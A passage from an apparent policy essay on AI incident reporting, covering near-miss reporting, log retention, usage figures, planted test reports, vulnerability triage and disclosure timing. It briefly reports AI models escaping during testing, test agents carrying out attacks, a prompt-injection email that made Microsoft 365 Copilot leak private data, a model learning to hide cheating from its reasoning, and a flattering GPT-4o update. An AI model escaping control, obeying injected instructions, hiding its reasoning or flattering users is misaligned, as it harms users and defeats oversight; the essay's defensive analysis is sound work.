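Before the Hugging Face breach, a duty to report near misses might have let someone outside OpenAI question its decision to keep testing after its models first escaped.

Near misses are far more common than injuries. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Many industries collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

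The usual model is aviation. Since 1975, pilots and other staff have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than two million reports. The railway regulator copied it, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined.

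AI companies probably resemble the railways more than the airlines. They compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and AI has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. A purely voluntary scheme could therefore attract few reports. Requiring large developers to report near misses, without penalising them for the near misses themselves, seems more promising. This protection should not cover a company that repeatedly reports the same near miss without acting on it.

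The definition would also need to exclude routine attempts, because attackers send hidden instructions to popular chatbots all the time and a report on each one would be useless. One workable definition would require that an attack or fault got past at least one safeguard and that only another safeguard or luck prevented harm. It would include tampering with a ventilator in a storeroom but exclude an instruction that a chatbot's first filter blocked.

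### Logs that let someone look again

The UK AI Security Institute could trace its test agents' attacks because it had kept records of every run. Few AI incident investigators would have so much evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools an agent used. Some of this would go into the incident report, and investigators could request the rest.

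In one attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, security testers hid instructions in an email and extracted a user's private information without the user knowing. The user's own request could look ordinary, so an investigator would need a record of everything the assistant had read, including the email.

Even carefully kept logs have gaps. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a company can't see what happens after its agent passes an infectious prompt to another company's agent. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating taught it to hide the behaviour.

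Companies must also keep logs long enough to investigate complaints that arrive late. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a patient learns of a missed tumour a year later, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days will have no logs of the case to examine.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since these logs may contain medical questions, private messages and passwords. Replacing names with codes helps, but attackers can sometimes still identify people. Companies may also keep fewer records if they expect someone to use them in a lawsuit.

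One compromise would be to keep full logs for a short time and a much smaller record for years. The smaller record would hold times, version numbers and a fingerprint of each input, which is a short code calculated from the input file. Altering the file changes its fingerprint. If a hospital fingerprinted a CT scan at the scanner and the AI company fingerprinted it again on arrival, a mismatch would show that the scan had changed on the way. Neither party would need to store an extra copy of the scan. This wouldn't detect an attacker who altered the image inside the scanner before the first fingerprint was taken.

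### How much people use the system

The argument over TruDi, the surgical navigation system, is hard to settle without usage figures, which incident counts for general AI also lack. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls for better figures on exposure and more detailed timestamps, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to compare AI incident data over time.

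The OECD format has an optional field for how widely a system is deployed, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. These bands are too broad for calculating an incident rate. A chatbot that grew from one million to nine million users within the same country could stay in one band while its incidents rose ninefold with no change in safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute discusses a proposal for companies to disclose usage patterns in regular transparency reports, as online platforms do. Those reports would be more useful for calculating rates if they gave monthly figures for each version.

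Companies already count usage for billing, so reporting it should take little extra work. They may object that the figures would help competitors, but a regulator could publish only the incident rates. Choosing the unit of use is harder. If an agent takes a thousand small actions to complete one task for a customer, the company could make it look safer by counting each action as a use. Regulators would therefore have to set the unit for each type of product.

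Usage figures also don't show what share of failures people report. Comparing overlapping sources can help estimate it. Suppose users report 100 failures, the company's monitors find 50, and 10 appear in both lists. The monitors caught 10% of the failures that users reported. If they catch the same share of all failures, the total is about 500, and 360 of them appear in neither list. The true total is probably higher, because users and monitors both tend to notice the most obvious failures.

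### Planted test reports

Most reporting systems never measure how well they detect incidents. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping the average time to detection as short as possible. This is a sensible aim, but the average is misleading if it covers only detected incidents. A system that detects three attacks within two days and misses seven others has an average detection time of at most two days.

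Planted reports avoid this because the sender knows about every one. The 2012 researchers had a single example, the defibrillator report that took months to appear in MAUDE. A regulator could do the same routinely. Each year, an independent auditor might send 20 invented reports through the normal channels and record whether staff acknowledged each one, passed it to the right people and recognised a possible attack.

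Some tests should consist of several reports. For example, the auditor could invent reports of delayed ambulances in three cities, all using the same version of a program. Each delay alone would seem to be the result of a busy night, and the test would be whether anyone connected the reports.

If staff recognised 15 of 20 tests, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 91%. This estimate is imprecise, but much better than none. Even if staff recognised all 20, the system could be missing up to about 14% of such reports.

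The auditor would need a sealed list of the tests so that staff could remove them from public data, and a way to stop a test before it caused a recall or an emergency response. If tests were frequent, staff might begin to dismiss strange reports as drills, so the auditor should keep tests rare compared with real reports. The auditor should also base tests on real reports so that staff can't recognise them by their style.

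Planted reports measure only what happens after someone submits a report. We would need exercises like the mock intensive care ward in Germany, which cost far more to run, to test whether a nurse or a dispatcher would suspect the AI.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

A system for collecting vulnerability reports could quickly become overloaded. Researchers and companies already record tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities each year, and no team can deal with them all at once.

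Security teams can set priorities by first fixing the flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Suppose there are 100,000 flaws on record, attackers use 1,400 of them (1.4%), and a team can fix 2,000. If the team chose flaws at random, it would expect to fix only about 28 of the 1,400. If it started with the flaws attackers were known to use, it could fix all 1,400 and another 600. CISA keeps a public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities for this purpose.

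However, ranking flaws by known exploitation works only after somebody has been attacked and the attack has been noticed. The flaw in Abbott's pacemakers would have stayed near the bottom because nobody is known to have used it, even though an attack could have killed a patient. The method also works poorly for weaknesses that nearly all language models share. Knowing that attackers already exploit prompt injection, for example, doesn't help a company decide which of its products to protect first. A better order would be to fix exploited flaws first, then those that could cause death or serious injury even if no attack is known, and then the rest.

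Maintainers may also be unable to fix software flaws as fast as others find them. Suppose a company uses AI to search widely used software and reports 5,000 flaws to the maintainers. If they fix 200 (4%), attackers with similar tools may also find the 4,800 that remain.

A regulator would learn more from tracking whether each flaw has been confirmed, whether a fix exists and how many users have installed it than from counting reports. If it judged its system by the number of reports, it would count all 5,000 as a success. Abbott had a fix for its implants, but most of them still lacked it in 2020.

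### Public or confidential?

Public records let outsiders find things the regulator missed. Nearly everything known about the weaknesses of MAUDE comes from researchers who could download it. Publicity also pressures companies. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful.

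Attackers can use a detailed report on an unfixed flaw to exploit that flaw. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of such reports would be an attractive target. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report, and reporters decide where to send it.

Confidentiality can also lead people to report incidents they otherwise wouldn't. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for a lawsuit. Outside researchers found the flaws behind most of the device alerts with a known source, and they may want protection too. Yet only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports.

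Confidential sharing helps only if the information reaches everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that send out reports by tag, so Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

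The choice doesn't have to be the same for every part of a report. FDA's exemption for companies that share flaws through an ISAO speeds up fixes but can leave no Part 806 report at all. Delayed publication would keep most of the benefit:

| Information | Who receives it first | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people, without names | Regulator and developer | Within weeks |
| A short notice that a serious flaw exists | Developers of affected systems | When users can protect themselves, or at a fixed deadline |
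| How to exploit the flaw | Developers of affected systems | After most users have the fix, or at a later deadline |
| Full logs and personal data | Investigators | Never |

The deadlines are necessary because some AI weaknesses, such as prompt injection, have no complete fix and would never be made public if publication had to wait for one. But some users will still be vulnerable when the details come out. Ninety days might be enough to fix a flaw in a website, but a flaw in an implant could take much longer if the fix requires a clinic visit.

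### Where AI stops resembling a device

A device has an intended use, so FDA can compare its performance with that use. A general-purpose model has many uses, from planning diets to repairing databases, so there is no single specification for judging whether it has malfunctioned. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that FDA's approach works best for finished applications, because nobody can list all the possible harms of a base model in advance. For base models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole financial system.

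A strong argument for collecting harm reports by application is that an application, such as a program that ranks emergency calls, has a clear purpose even if the model it runs on doesn't. But the model's developer must also receive those reports, since a weakness in one model could affect thousands of applications.

Reports about medical devices usually begin with a patient and a hospital, but a person rejected for a job by an AI program may not know the program exists, let alone which company made it. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends telling people which model an application uses and considering an ombudsman to take complaints. Most complaints would probably go first to the business that sold or provided the application. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and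 only 10% told a government agency. Companies that sell AI applications would therefore need a duty to pass on serious complaints, much as hospitals must tell device manufacturers about serious injuries.

AI systems also change far more often than medical devices. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A yearly report on such a product would be out of date by the time it was read, and an investigator would need the history of every change.

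Open-weight models, which anyone can download, differ most clearly from regulated devices. A device manufacturer can at least try to trace its pumps, but a developer can't find or disable every copy of a downloaded model. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes letting regulators require developers and hosting sites such as Hugging Face to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. That would slow its spread but leave existing copies working. Nobody could count how often people used those copies, so the usage figures would be incomplete. The closest equivalent to a recall is probably a warning to everyone who built a product on the model.

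### Should security agencies run detection instead?

Some of these differences suggest giving AI incident monitoring to security bodies. Their staff already look for people who are trying to hide, which device regulators were not set up to do. The UK AI Security Institute learned of its own agents' attacks through general security monitoring rather than an incident report. FDA had no shared mailbox for vulnerability reports at the time of its 2018 audit. Companies may also put more trust in security bodies that don't regulate them, as pilots did in NASA. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may prefer not to receive reports that make it look bad.

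*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that the government should support information-sharing and rapid responses to specific threats, and that defenders should get early access to powerful new tools. It mainly opposes requiring developers to prove a model safe before release. That objection hardly applies to monitoring after release, which a country can have with or without premarket approval.

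Moving AI incident reports to security agencies would not by itself put them in one place. Wei and Heim report that 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. More importantly, security staff seldom see what happens to the people affected. In the glucose attack, the false readings could look like normal network traffic. The evidence of a problem would be a man with dangerously low blood sugar, and his doctors would have no reason to call a cybersecurity agency.

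The work therefore seems better divided. Security bodies would receive reports of vulnerabilities, search through logs and coordinate fixes, while the regulator for each use, such as medicine or emergency services, would collect reports of harm and order products off the market. Either could open a joint investigation when the same system and version appeared in both sets of records, which would otherwise stay as disconnected as they are in Korea.
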